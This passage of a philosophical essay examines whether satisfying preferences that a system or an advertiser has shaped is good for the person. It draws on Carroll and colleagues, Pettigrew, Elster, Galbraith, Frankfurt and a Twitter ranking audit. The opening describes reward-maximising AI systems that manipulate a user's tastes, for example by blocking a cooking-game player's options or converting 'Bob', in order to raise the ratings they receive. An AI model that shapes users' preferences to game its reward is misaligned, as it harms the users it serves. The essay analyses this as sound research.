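They also describe a cooking game in which a robot can interfere under either rule. A human player carries onions to the pots and plates to the counter, and doing a task makes him like it more. Let θ be the weight he puts on onions, from 0 to 1, with the rest on plates. Each onion he delivers moves θ halfway to 1, so a player who begins at 0 goes to ½ and then to ¾. Every soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who prefers carrying onions gets more chances to do what he likes. A robot maximising real-time reward would therefore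 block the plates until the player gives up on them and learns to like carrying onions. A robot serving his original preference for plates would block the onions to keep that preference from changing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Result for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person as she is at each step | Converts him if there are three or more steps | Pays the system to turn her into someone who gives higher ratings |
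| **Final reward** | The person as she is at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores what every earlier self thought |
| **Initial reward** | The person as she was at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a believer | Blocks real changes of mind, and may push her into a life she hates |
| **Natural shifts reward** | The selves she would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help her improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
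| **Constrained real-time reward** | Her present self at each step, but the system may not alter how her judgement develops | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| **Myopic reward** | Her present self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a believer | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| **Privileged reward** | One self that somebody has picked as the right one | Depends on which Bob they pick | Needs a judgement about who is right, and can still change her |
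| **ParetoUD** | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective to permit some influence. The system may act only if every possible self would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may persuade Taylor to become either. The rule extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is acceptable if the person thinks it beneficial both before and after.

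Nadia's evenings would fail this test if, a year ago, she would have called two hours of video a waste and preferred to go without the app. The test can also be too strict, because it gives a veto to every self the system *could* produce, including ones it never will. A very persuasive system could turn Nadia into many different people, and for almost any improvement in her life, at least one of them would probably object. The test therefore allows a system to do less for its users when it has more power over their tastes.

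Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems so cautious that they do little and systems that rely on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends who are changing, and do so in acceptable ways, without a theory of how to do it.

### Giving each self a share

People face a version of this problem in their own decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. One of his characters, Cheragh, is considering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the quality of the book, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same, and she would wish she had. Cheragh will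 regret whatever she does, while Parfit would have regretted neither the party nor the evening with *King Lear*. Neither of them can tell which option is better from whether they would regret it.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of different selves with different values. She should use her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, but value the outcomes by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves think of them:

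value of an outcome = (past weight × past rating) + (present weight × present rating) + (future weight × future rating)

Another of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Conservation offers more room for self-direction and suits her present values better. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity more, and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose she rates conservation at 7 and would still do so after choosing it, while she rates police work at 3 now but would rate it at 8 after choosing it. Leaving her past self aside, let w be the weight on her future self and 1 − w the weight on her present self, so that the weights add up to 1. Conservation then scores 7, and police work scores 3 × (1 − w) + 8 × w = 3 + 5w. She should join the police only if w is above 0.8.

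In one example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. She has a reason to join the band only if her past self's preferences still count for something.

A compromise like this is attractive when a person is choosing for herself, but it gives less protection against a system that can choose what sort of future self to create. Natural Bob rates a life of conspiracy content at −100 per step and converted Bob rates it at 100, while leaving Bob alone scores 10 throughout. If the future self has weight w, conversion scores higher when −100 × (1 − w) + 100 × w is more than 10, so w must be above 0.55. If the system can instead make Bob a fanatic who rates each step at 1,000, conversion scores higher at any weight above 0.1. Present Bob's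 ratings can then be outweighed even when they have almost nine-tenths of the weight, because the system has created a future self whose ratings are so high.

We could stop this by making every self rate its options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Leaving Bob alone then scores 1, since he is content now and will remain so. Converting him scores 0 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = w, which can't be more than 1, so fanaticism no longer helps justify converting him. But Diana's options get the same scores as Bob's, so the trainer can't justify nudging her off the couch either. Pettigrew devotes a whole chapter to whether we can compare ratings between selves at all.

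Carroll and colleagues consider his framework an advance but raise other difficulties. A person who resets the weights at every decision may start plans that she later abandons, even if each set of weights is reasonable. Her present ratings may already include how much she cares about her future selves, so a separate weight could count that concern twice. And when a company's system makes the choice, the company has to set the weights. If changed users watch more, the company earns more by giving the future self a large weight.

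*The Desire Machine* also considers the view that a change of desire is acceptable if it makes a person's desires fit together better. That would rule out a sudden switch to wanting everything to be as it already is. The paper objects that coherence is too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires has no conflicts among them. The view also rules out ordinary growing up, because an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. The loop raises a further problem because a feed changes tastes a little at a time. Each change may fit well with the tastes Nadia had the week before, even if a year of them leaves her with tastes she would once have rejected.

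The paper's own answer is that satisfying a desire does more good the more its object is worth desiring. Worth can vary between creatures, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog, but it doesn't depend only on what the creature wants. On this view, the app could benefit Nadia by teaching her to love films about the deep sea, and would do her less good by teaching her to crave the next clip, even if it reliably satisfied both desires. This answer, like the hybrid accounts that multiply enjoyment by worth, means that Nadia is no longer the final judge of her own good.

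## Does it matter where a preference came from?

We could treat Nadia as the judge of her own good and still set aside some of her preferences because they arose in the wrong way. A bribed juror's vote shouldn't count, however sincerely she now believes in it. Similarly, perhaps Nadia's fondness for the app should count for less because the app produced it. Philosophers first developed this idea for people with too few options, which is nearly the opposite of her situation.

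### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and tells himself that they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being excluded from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Someone who put the grapes out of his reach, and then defended this by saying that he doesn't want them, would be arguing in a circle.

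Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive*. A person's preference for A over B is adaptive if she prefers A *because* B is unavailable to her. Someone who has always disliked grapes doesn't have an adaptive preference, even if she can't get any. Nor does someone who still longs for grapes but has stopped jumping for them, since she has changed only her behaviour. For Elster, people form adaptive preferences non-consciously. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that they do so in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

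Nadia's liking for the app doesn't fit this definition, because the app gave her a new option. If her friends moved abroad and she then decided that having company was overrated, that would be an adaptive preference.

### Contentment among the deprived

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people who adjust to serious deprivation. Sen wrote about landless labourers and dominated wives who learn to want little and be grateful for small mercies. Suppose a woman in a village without a school or clinic rates her life at 8 out of 10, while a man in a comfortable suburb rates his at 5. A government that went by these ratings would send its money to the suburb. Sen and Nussbaum therefore favour judging lives by what people are actually able to do and be, which they call the *capability approach*.

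Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. Most children would like to fly, and they give up the wish when they learn they can't. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Nussbaum counts this as an adaptive preference and thinks people are better off for having it. The villager who no longer wants schooling and the child who no longer wants to fly have both adjusted to what was possible. The obvious difference is that schooling is a basic human good and flying isn't. But that explanation relies on an objective list of goods rather than on how the two preferences formed.

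### In defence of adapting

Breakey thinks critics run together several psychological changes that look alike from outside. He distinguishes five. Here they are for an invented dancer, Rosa, whose knee injury has ended her career:

| Change | What happens to Rosa |
|---|---|
| **Moral disapproval** | She still wants to dance but now believes that dancing is wrong |
| **Resignation** | She still wants to dance but has learned that nothing she does helps, or that her wishes don't matter |
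| **Hellenistic adaptation** | She stops wanting to dance, because wanting it only made her unhappy |
| **Sour grapes** | She decides, without evidence, that dancing was never worth doing |
| **Emotional smearing** | She dwells on blisters and bad pay whenever she thinks of dancing, but would go back tomorrow if her knee healed |

Rosa might tell a survey that she is fine in all five cases. In the first two she still wants to dance and can't, so even a simple desire theory can explain what is wrong. In the fourth she has a false belief, which an informed-preference account would correct. The last hides a desire she still has. Only the third, Hellenistic adaptation, removes the desire without deceiving her. Breakey, who names it after the Stoics and Epicureans, argues that it is usually wise. It spares her repeated disappointment, anxiety about something she can't control, the discomfort of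 the craving, and the conflict between a hopeless desire and her other aims.

Elster objected that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, because circumstances produce them without the person's awareness. He made an exception for people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics did. Breakey replies that most people fall somewhere in between. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs and tells himself to grow up is helping to shape what he wants, even without following a Stoic programme.

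The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and doesn't require a preference to begin autonomously. On his test, as Breakey reports it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. For example, a man might take up the cello because his town has no violin teacher, and later not want to swap it for any other instrument. The lack of a violin teacher doesn't seem to make his love of the cello suspect. Nadia might pass Bruckner's test too, unless the app has also affected how she reflects.

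People can also use the idea of adaptation as an excuse for not listening to others. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they wouldn't choose to be rid of their disability. Others often explain this away as adjustment to misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the same reasoning would discredit a gay man in a hostile society who says he is glad to be gay, since he also has fewer options than his neighbours. Yet we don't dismiss what he says. A critic who accepts his testimony but rejects the disabled person's must already believe that disability is bad for people, which is what the disabled person denies.

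Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. We can see why this is plausible by comparing two women who both prefer staying at home to having a career. The first adjusted her preference because no employer near her would hire a woman. The second had every opportunity and was never interested. If the first woman's life lacks achievement, so does the second's. If the first would want a career once she knew what one was like, her preference is uninformed, and we can say so without mentioning adaptation.

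There is no agreed answer to Dorsey. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) reports many competing explanations of what is wrong with adaptive preferences, and no consensus. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. If so, the verdict depends on which point in her life we judge from, as it did for Bob and his conspiracy theories.

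Elster's circle is still a problem, because it concerns what a preference can justify. The first woman may be as well off at home as the second. But employers who refuse to hire women can't defend the refusal by saying that the first woman doesn't want a job, since their refusal is the reason she doesn't. Breakey also accepts adaptive preferences as authoritative for the people who hold them, but warns against giving them certain roles in politics. Whether satisfying a preference is good for the person is therefore a separate question from whether the preference can justify whatever produced it.

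### Wants that come with the goods

A preference can also arise because somebody supplies its object. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used this idea to attack consumer society in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists defended ever-rising production by arguing that it satisfied people's wants. Galbraith answered that in rich countries production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours own, and actively, through advertising. He called this the *dependence effect*.

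John Kenneth Galbraith objected to how some wants are created, not to how silly they are. He imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or chamber pots. We would have every reason to help him find the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he should get rid of the demons instead of getting more goods.

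Galbraith concluded that a society that produces more may be no better off, because it has more wants to satisfy. Suppose a household has ten equally strong wants and satisfies eight. Production rises, advertising creates five new wants, and the household satisfies all five. It now satisfies thirteen of fifteen, still leaving two unmet. An additive desire theorist scores this as a rise from 8 − 2 = 6 to 13 − 2 = 11. An antifrustrationist, who counts only unmet wants, gives −2 both times. Galbraith's conclusion follows easily on the antifrustrationist view but not on the additive one, and he doesn't argue for either.

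Galbraith also treats two claims as one. The first is that a want can't be urgent if somebody had to contrive it. His evidence is that a hungry man never needs an advertisement to tell him about food. But a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and still urgently need somebody to tell him about it. The second claim is that a want can't justify the process that created it. To illustrate the blindness of economists, Galbraith imagines a humanitarian who begs for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. This example supports the second claim, because the pedestrians' need for beds doesn't justify the doctor's driving. But it counts against the first, because their need is as urgent as any other patient's.

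The economist Friedrich Hayek published the best-known reply to Galbraith, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, in 1961. He agrees that most wants depend on what other people produce, but argues that we can't conclude anything from this about how important they are. He suggests that the only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. People didn't want novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. Schools even teach a taste for literature deliberately, and employ writers to help. If Galbraith's argument worked, it would show that literature, music and painting are nearly worthless.

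Hayek's examples refute the idea that wants must begin inside a person to matter. They are weaker against Galbraith's point about justification, because a defender of novels can cite what novels do for people as well as the fact that readers now want them. If her only defense were the demand that novels had created, Galbraith's complaint would apply to her too.

Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this was impossible because each producer competes with many others and consumers can compare their offers. Even if someone faced pressure from only one producer, he argued, the example of other people would soon offset it.

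Personalised systems weaken these safeguards without removing them. An advertiser in 1961 showed everyone the same poster and waited for the sales figures. Nadia's app responds to her alone, many times an evening, and she now spends less time with the friends whose example might have led her to want other things. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". The warning is theoretical, as is Carroll and colleagues' model of the same loop. Nadia can still delete the app or open a rival's, so it influences her wants but does not determine them in Hayek's sense.

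### The quarrel over persuasive advertising

Galbraith and Hayek argued about whole economies, while two philosophers later asked whether an advertisement violates the autonomy of the person who sees it. In *Advertising and behavior control*, Arrington (1982) examined techniques such as puffery (exaggerated praise of a product) and subliminal messages. He analysed autonomous desire, rational desire, free choice and control, and concluded that advertising doesn't inherently or frequently violate autonomy in any of these senses.

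His account of autonomous desire resembles Frankfurt's. A desire is a person's own if she accepts it, and not her own if she rejects it and would like to be rid of it. The lecture outline *Roger Arrington, "Advertising and Behavior Control"* applies this to a woman who learns from an advertisement that she wants a face cream. If she really wants the cream and doesn't reject the desire, it is hers. On this view, the dependence effect can be real without undermining autonomy.

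In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. Crisp argued that it removes autonomy because it causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision. Suppose the face-cream advertisement shows a lonely woman who uses the cream and is soon surrounded by friends. A lonely viewer may come to want the cream without noticing that the friends are what attract her. She accepts her desire, which meets Arrington's standard for autonomy, but she never had a chance to consider whether the cream was a sensible way to make friends.

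Crisp seems right that accepting a desire isn't enough, at least when the person doesn't know what the desire is really for. But his claim about decision is too strong for most advertisements. Plenty of people see the lonely woman and her new friends and don't buy any cream. Arrington's claim that advertising doesn't *frequently* violate autonomy depends on how advertisements affect people, which analyzing the word "autonomy" can't establish. The dispute leaves open whether the buyer benefits. Crisp addresses that separately, arguing against Philip Nelson's view that persuasive advertising serves consumers' interests even if it overrides their autonomy.

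### The music teacher and the feed

Nadia's niece Maya is ten and would rather play football than the piano, but her parents pay for lessons anyway. Five years later she loves Bach, plays for two hours every evening, and wants her teacher to find her more of his music. The teacher has created a taste and then satisfied it, for money, in a child who didn't ask for it. If that history discredited a preference, it would count against Maya's love of Bach more than against Nadia's liking for videos. Most people think better of the teacher than of the feed, so they need to find some other difference between the two.

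**Whose interest guides it.** The teacher wants Maya to flourish, while the company wants Nadia's viewing time. Yet a taste can be good for someone even if selfish people gave it to her. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would be worse off without it. Kind intentions don't guarantee a good result, since a devoted teacher can drive a child to hate music. Motives matter more when things go wrong. If Maya becomes miserable, a teacher who cares about her will notice and change the lessons. If Nadia becomes miserable but keeps watching, a feed that learns from viewing time has nothing in its data that would lead it to change. This difference would remain even if the company's staff were as kind as the teacher, as long as the feed still learned from viewing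 time.

**Openness.** Maya's teacher can say, "You'll find this dull for a month and then you'll like it," while Nadia's app ranks her videos without explaining why. For Nadia's wellbeing, openness is mostly useful as protection, because she can resist a change in her tastes more easily if she knows it is happening. Parfit's drug supplier is completely open about his injections, but that doesn't make the addiction good for you. And parents who play Bach in the car, secretly hoping their daughter will grow fond of it, don't make her fondness worthless, though secrecy may wrong someone even when it doesn't harm her.

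**Ease of leaving.** The feed is easier to leave, at least in principle. Nadia can delete the app in a few seconds, whereas Maya's parents have paid until the summer. But some of the best acquired abilities are impossible to give up. An adult who can read can't look at a street sign and see only shapes, and nobody thinks literacy is bad for that reason. If Nadia could easily stop and carries on, that is some evidence of what she values. The evidence is weaker if stopping is hard, as it seemed to be for the many phone users who set limits on their own apps. Even when stopping is easy, someone may carry on just because she has never thought of anything better.

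**Options widened or narrowed.** Bach helped Maya enjoy a great deal of other music, and she can still enjoy football. Months of short clips may have made books feel so slow to Nadia that an evening of reading is no longer a real option, even with the books on her shelf. This would reverse Elster's story of the fox, who lost his taste for the grapes after he could no longer have them. But the number of options gained or lost doesn't show whether a change was good for someone. A serious pianist gives up most other careers and a recovering alcoholic gives up bars, yet both may be better off, while an introduction to heroin adds an option and is likely to do harm.

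It would be better to ask, following Mill's warning, whether Nadia has lost the ability to enjoy something that was good for her. She could partly test this by putting her phone away for a few weeks and seeing whether a novel can still absorb her. If it can, and she goes back to the videos anyway, the worry about narrowing is much weaker. If it can't, we still need to know how much reading was worth to her, which we can't learn from how she lost the ability to enjoy it.

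Coming to enjoy an activity in an unobjectionable way doesn't make the activity worthwhile either. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose a friend openly taught him to love it, for his benefit, and that he could stop whenever he liked and still enjoy everything he used to enjoy. A desire theorist will say the counting is good for him, while an objective-list theorist will doubt that it adds much to his life. Neither has a reason to change her mind on learning that the friend behaved well.

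## Reflective endorsement as a test

How someone acquired a taste doesn't settle whether satisfying it is good for her, so many writers look at what she thinks of the taste now. They hold that satisfying it contributes to her good only if she approves of having the taste, or would approve after thinking it over.

An endorsement test could keep what is attractive about desire theories while avoiding their worst results. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces part of their appeal to the fact that getting what we want matters to us, which explains why a person's wellbeing is good *for her*. An objective list may lack this link, because if Nadia's good needn't be anything she cares about, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes this as a problem of alienation.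 A plain desire theory avoids the problem but also counts the morning craving of Parfit's addict. Under an endorsement test, the addict can disown his craving, and his good still depends on his own attitudes.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt developed his idea of second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, in a 1971 essay about what makes someone a person. According to course notes from Pomona College, he reserves the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He illustrates a second-order desire without this volition by imagining a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons.

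Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The *unwilling addict* craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The *wanton* addict has similar cravings but never considers whether he wants to act on them. The *willing addict* is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

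An endorsement test sensibly discounts the unwilling addict's craving, because he doesn't endorse it. The willing addict is a harder case because he does endorse his craving, and so passes the test. Frankfurt thinks that he takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it, but that his will isn't free, since he would crave the drug even if he disapproved of the craving. On Scanlon's reading, the addict's approval merely happens to agree with his craving.

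Nadia could be in the same position. She is glad that she wants to open the app, but her gladness may have nothing to do with why she opens it. She can test this by recalling evenings when she disapproved of watching, such as the night before an early train, when she meant to stop at nine. If she stopped, her approval has some effect on what she does. If she was still watching at eleven, her approval probably makes no difference on other nights either.

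Lack of control doesn't make something bad for a person, though. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, and are glad of it. Endorsement doesn't make something good either. Frankfurt was explaining when a desire is a person's own. The willing addict's desire can be his own even if it ruins his liver. Nadia's defender needs a further claim about wellbeing to get from "this is what she truly wants" to "this is good for her".

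It is also unclear why a person's approval or disapproval of a desire should outrank the desire itself. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, with no special authority. For example, a man whose parents taught him that his attraction to other men is shameful may wish he didn't feel it, but he might be freer and happier if he acted on the attraction and dropped the wish. We could ask whether he approves of his disapproval, but then we could ask the same about that approval, and so on. According to Greenspan, Frankfurt brings in *wholeheartedness* to stop this regress. A wholehearted person has a clear commitment and isn't divided about it, so she has no conflict left to settle at a higher level, though she can still be wholehearted about a mistake.

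### Whose approval counts

Nadia might approve of her evenings only because she is missing some facts, so some philosophers ask what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a well-known account of this kind. As Murphy (1999) quotes Railton, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances. Rosati (1995) calls such theories *Ideal Advisor* accounts.

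Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would do him more good. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Lonnie may also come to want them without an advisor, because if he happens to drink some and feels better, he will tend to choose them next time. Railton uses this feedback to explain how people's wants come to fit their interests. It works best when the benefit is quick and easy to trace. When the app displaced Nadia's friends, her evenings got slightly worse on average, but no single evening felt bad, so she had little to learn from.

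Zhuang doubts that Railton can explain what is good in itself, as opposed to good as a means to something like health. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. On Railton's account, whether going would be good for David depends on whether his advisor, a fully informed version of himself, would want him to go. If only the advisor can tell, the account rests on a desire that it doesn't explain. If the advisor's desire comes from David's present love of music, David's good depends on what he already wants, whereas Railton hoped to base it on facts independent of David's opinions. If it comes from a love of music that David would acquire with full information, the actual David may feel nothing for music and have no reason to go.

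Railton could answer the last point by saying that the advisor is choosing for David as he is, and so needn't send him to a concert that would bore him. But the advisor would then have to decide whether David should acquire a taste for music. Nadia's critics and defenders disagree about a similar decision for her and short videos, and full information may not settle it.

The advisor also has to know what each possible life feels like to the person living it. The philosopher David Sobel argued that no single person could know this, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Nadia's advisor would need to know both how absorbing a novel is to someone who has never got used to short clips and how satisfying the clips are to someone who has, but learning what one is like might change how the other feels.

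The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing can improve someone's life unless she actually endorses it, a condition that philosophers call the *endorsement constraint*. For example, being much loved does little for the life of a misanthrope who thinks love worthless. Endorsement is necessary but not sufficient. Nadia's evenings add nothing to her life unless she thinks them worthwhile, and she could still be wrong about that.

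Dworkin also distinguished things a person merely happens to want, such as to sail well, from things she thinks she would be mistaken not to want, such as a close relationship with her children. Nadia may want the next clip without thinking that her life would have been worse if clips had never interested her. Her "I'm glad" might then express only satisfaction at getting what she happens to want. Taken strictly, though, the endorsement constraint implies that a scientist who cures a disease but is convinced her work is worthless would gain nothing from the achievement.

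The philosopher L. W. Sumner made approval part of happiness in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). On his account, a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. He discusses a woman who is happy with a partner who has been deceiving her. Sumner leaves it to her to decide, when she finds out, whether the happy years were a sham or were good anyway. In his view, information matters only if it would change how she feels about her life.

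We could apply Sumner's test by showing Nadia how highly she rated her evenings with friends a year ago. If she says she had forgotten how good those evenings were, her gladness was uninformed. If the ratings don't change her mind, Sumner would accept her judgement, provided it is also autonomous. It might not be autonomous if the app has affected how she thinks about her evenings as well as how she spends them.

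Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought the idea into public policy with *Nudge* (2008). They recommend arranging people's options in ways that make them better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a school cafeteria has to put some food first in the line. If pupils tend to take whatever comes first, the manager might as well put the fruit there. Thaler and Sunstein regard a choice as poor if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, so they don't treat whatever a pupil picks as her judgement.

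### Is there anyone to consult?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in a 2016 paper on what they call *preference purification*. Behavioural economists have found that seemingly irrelevant things, such as the order of the dishes in a cafeteria, affect people's choices. Many conclude that people make mistakes, and try to work out what people would choose if they didn't. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the faults would reveal the agent's consistent preferences.

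A customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. They ask us to suppose that we could remove any faults in how he chooses, giving him perfect attention, all the information he could use, unlimited intelligence and full self-control. He already knew what cake and fruit were, and no amount of logic will tell him which he feels like eating. He might just feel more like cake when he sees it first. If so, his preference depends on the display even though he has made no mistake, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to discover.

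Nadia's autoplay is a similar case. Suppose she feels like watching another video if one has already started, but phoning a friend if the screen goes dark. A designer who wants to respect her true preference about how to spend the next half hour can't find it by imagining her with a better brain, because she may have no such preference.

Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing several kinds of case. Sometimes people know what they want and need help getting it, like a driver who uses GPS to reach the airport. Sometimes they have a self-control problem and would welcome help with it. But he conceded that people may also be content with any of several outcomes, or may come to prefer whichever outcome the nudge produces. In those cases, he said, the standard "as judged by themselves" doesn't identify a single best design.

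The screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song supports his point about self-control, since most people who received a tool for limiting their phone use chose to restrict themselves. We can take those people at their word without assuming an inner rational agent. Sugden could still say that someone who plans to stop at nine and then watches until eleven may simply have changed her mind. That is plausible for one evening, but less so if she sets the same limit again every Sunday.

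Another view is that people form their preferences by reflecting, rather than discovering them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) take this view in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They built a system in which a language model helps people work out how they want an AI agent to behave. In one study, 21 participants watched an agent gather apples in a grid world divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The language model listed features of the agent's behaviour that each person seemed to be relying on, suggested others, and prompted them to explain why each did or didn't matter. Nine more people did the same for a self-driving car facing moral dilemmas. Across the two studies, a model that used these dialogues predicted people's judgements 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a similar model without the reflective step.

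The model predicted judgements that people made after the dialogue, so it may have learned what they already thought, or the dialogue may have led them to think in its terms. Someone who believes that people construct their preferences needn't mind the second possibility, since they never claimed that the judgements existed beforehand. But they must accept that a different conversation might have led to different judgements, which would make the test depend on who runs the conversation.

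Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection means the endorsement test can settle fewer questions, but it doesn't make the test useless. Nadia may have no settled view about the next half hour and still have a firm one about losing touch with her friends. Sugden would drop the search for people's true preferences and give them more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. That is a reasonable defence of letting Nadia have the app, but it doesn't support the claim that her evenings are good for her, because he deliberately sets that question aside.

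### Feeds and second-order desires

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown applies Frankfurt's hierarchy to the systems that choose what people see online. He takes authenticity to have several dimensions and concentrates on two. *Volitional alignment* means acting on desires one reflectively endorses. *Self-understanding* means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form good ones.

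Brown argues that today's feeds work against volitional alignment "by design" because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is poor evidence of second-order desires. Brown credits Amartya Sen with the point that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone, and illustrates it with a smoker. When we see the man light a cigarette, we can't tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Stopping on a video is just as ambiguous, and some of what a feed records, such as a few seconds' pause on something flashy, hardly counts as a decision.

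This argument shows that a feed could easily miss what people endorse. It doesn't show how often this happens, because what catches people's attention may also be what they are glad to see, and finding out requires asking them.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like those the site's engagement ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order, without advertisements,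 and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The chronological feed made a useful baseline because it already reflected people's choices about whom to follow. Any difference between the two feeds came from the ranking. This table gives some of the differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the ranked feed:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
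|---|---|---|
| **Anger the author expressed** | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| **Anger the reader felt** | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| **Reader wanted to see tweets like it** | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations each), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, on the theory that platforms want people to come back in a good mood. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but they also reported more anger, anxiety and sadness.

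Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's internal experiments found people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So the ranking increased use while showing people more of the political tweets they said they didn't want, but people slightly preferred its selection of tweets in general. Brown's "by design" is therefore too strong for the whole feed, though it fits the political part.

The researchers next simulated a feed that people would endorse. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of roughly twenty tweets for each person. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the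 other side stayed about as common. So people may endorse a feed that flatters their side and insults the other. To reduce this hostility, the researchers had to add a value of their own to what users said they wanted, by breaking ties in favour of tweets without it. This removed much of the hostility without giving readers a more one-sided feed.

These are stated preferences, and they probably fall short of reflective endorsement. People judged about twenty tweets in one sitting, possibly with less care by the end, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. The ranking also influenced the chronological baseline, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. The audit covers Twitter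 in early 2023 and is a weak guide to Nadia's video app.

Brown wants platforms to ask people what they want from their feeds. Platforms could survey their users, let them choose between ranking systems run by other organisations, or let them describe in ordinary language what a feed should show. He acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have, but hopes that better ones would attract more interest. Controls could also prevent useful surprises. Recommendations led the journalist Ellie House to realise that she was bisexual, but she would probably never have asked for the playlists that set her thinking.

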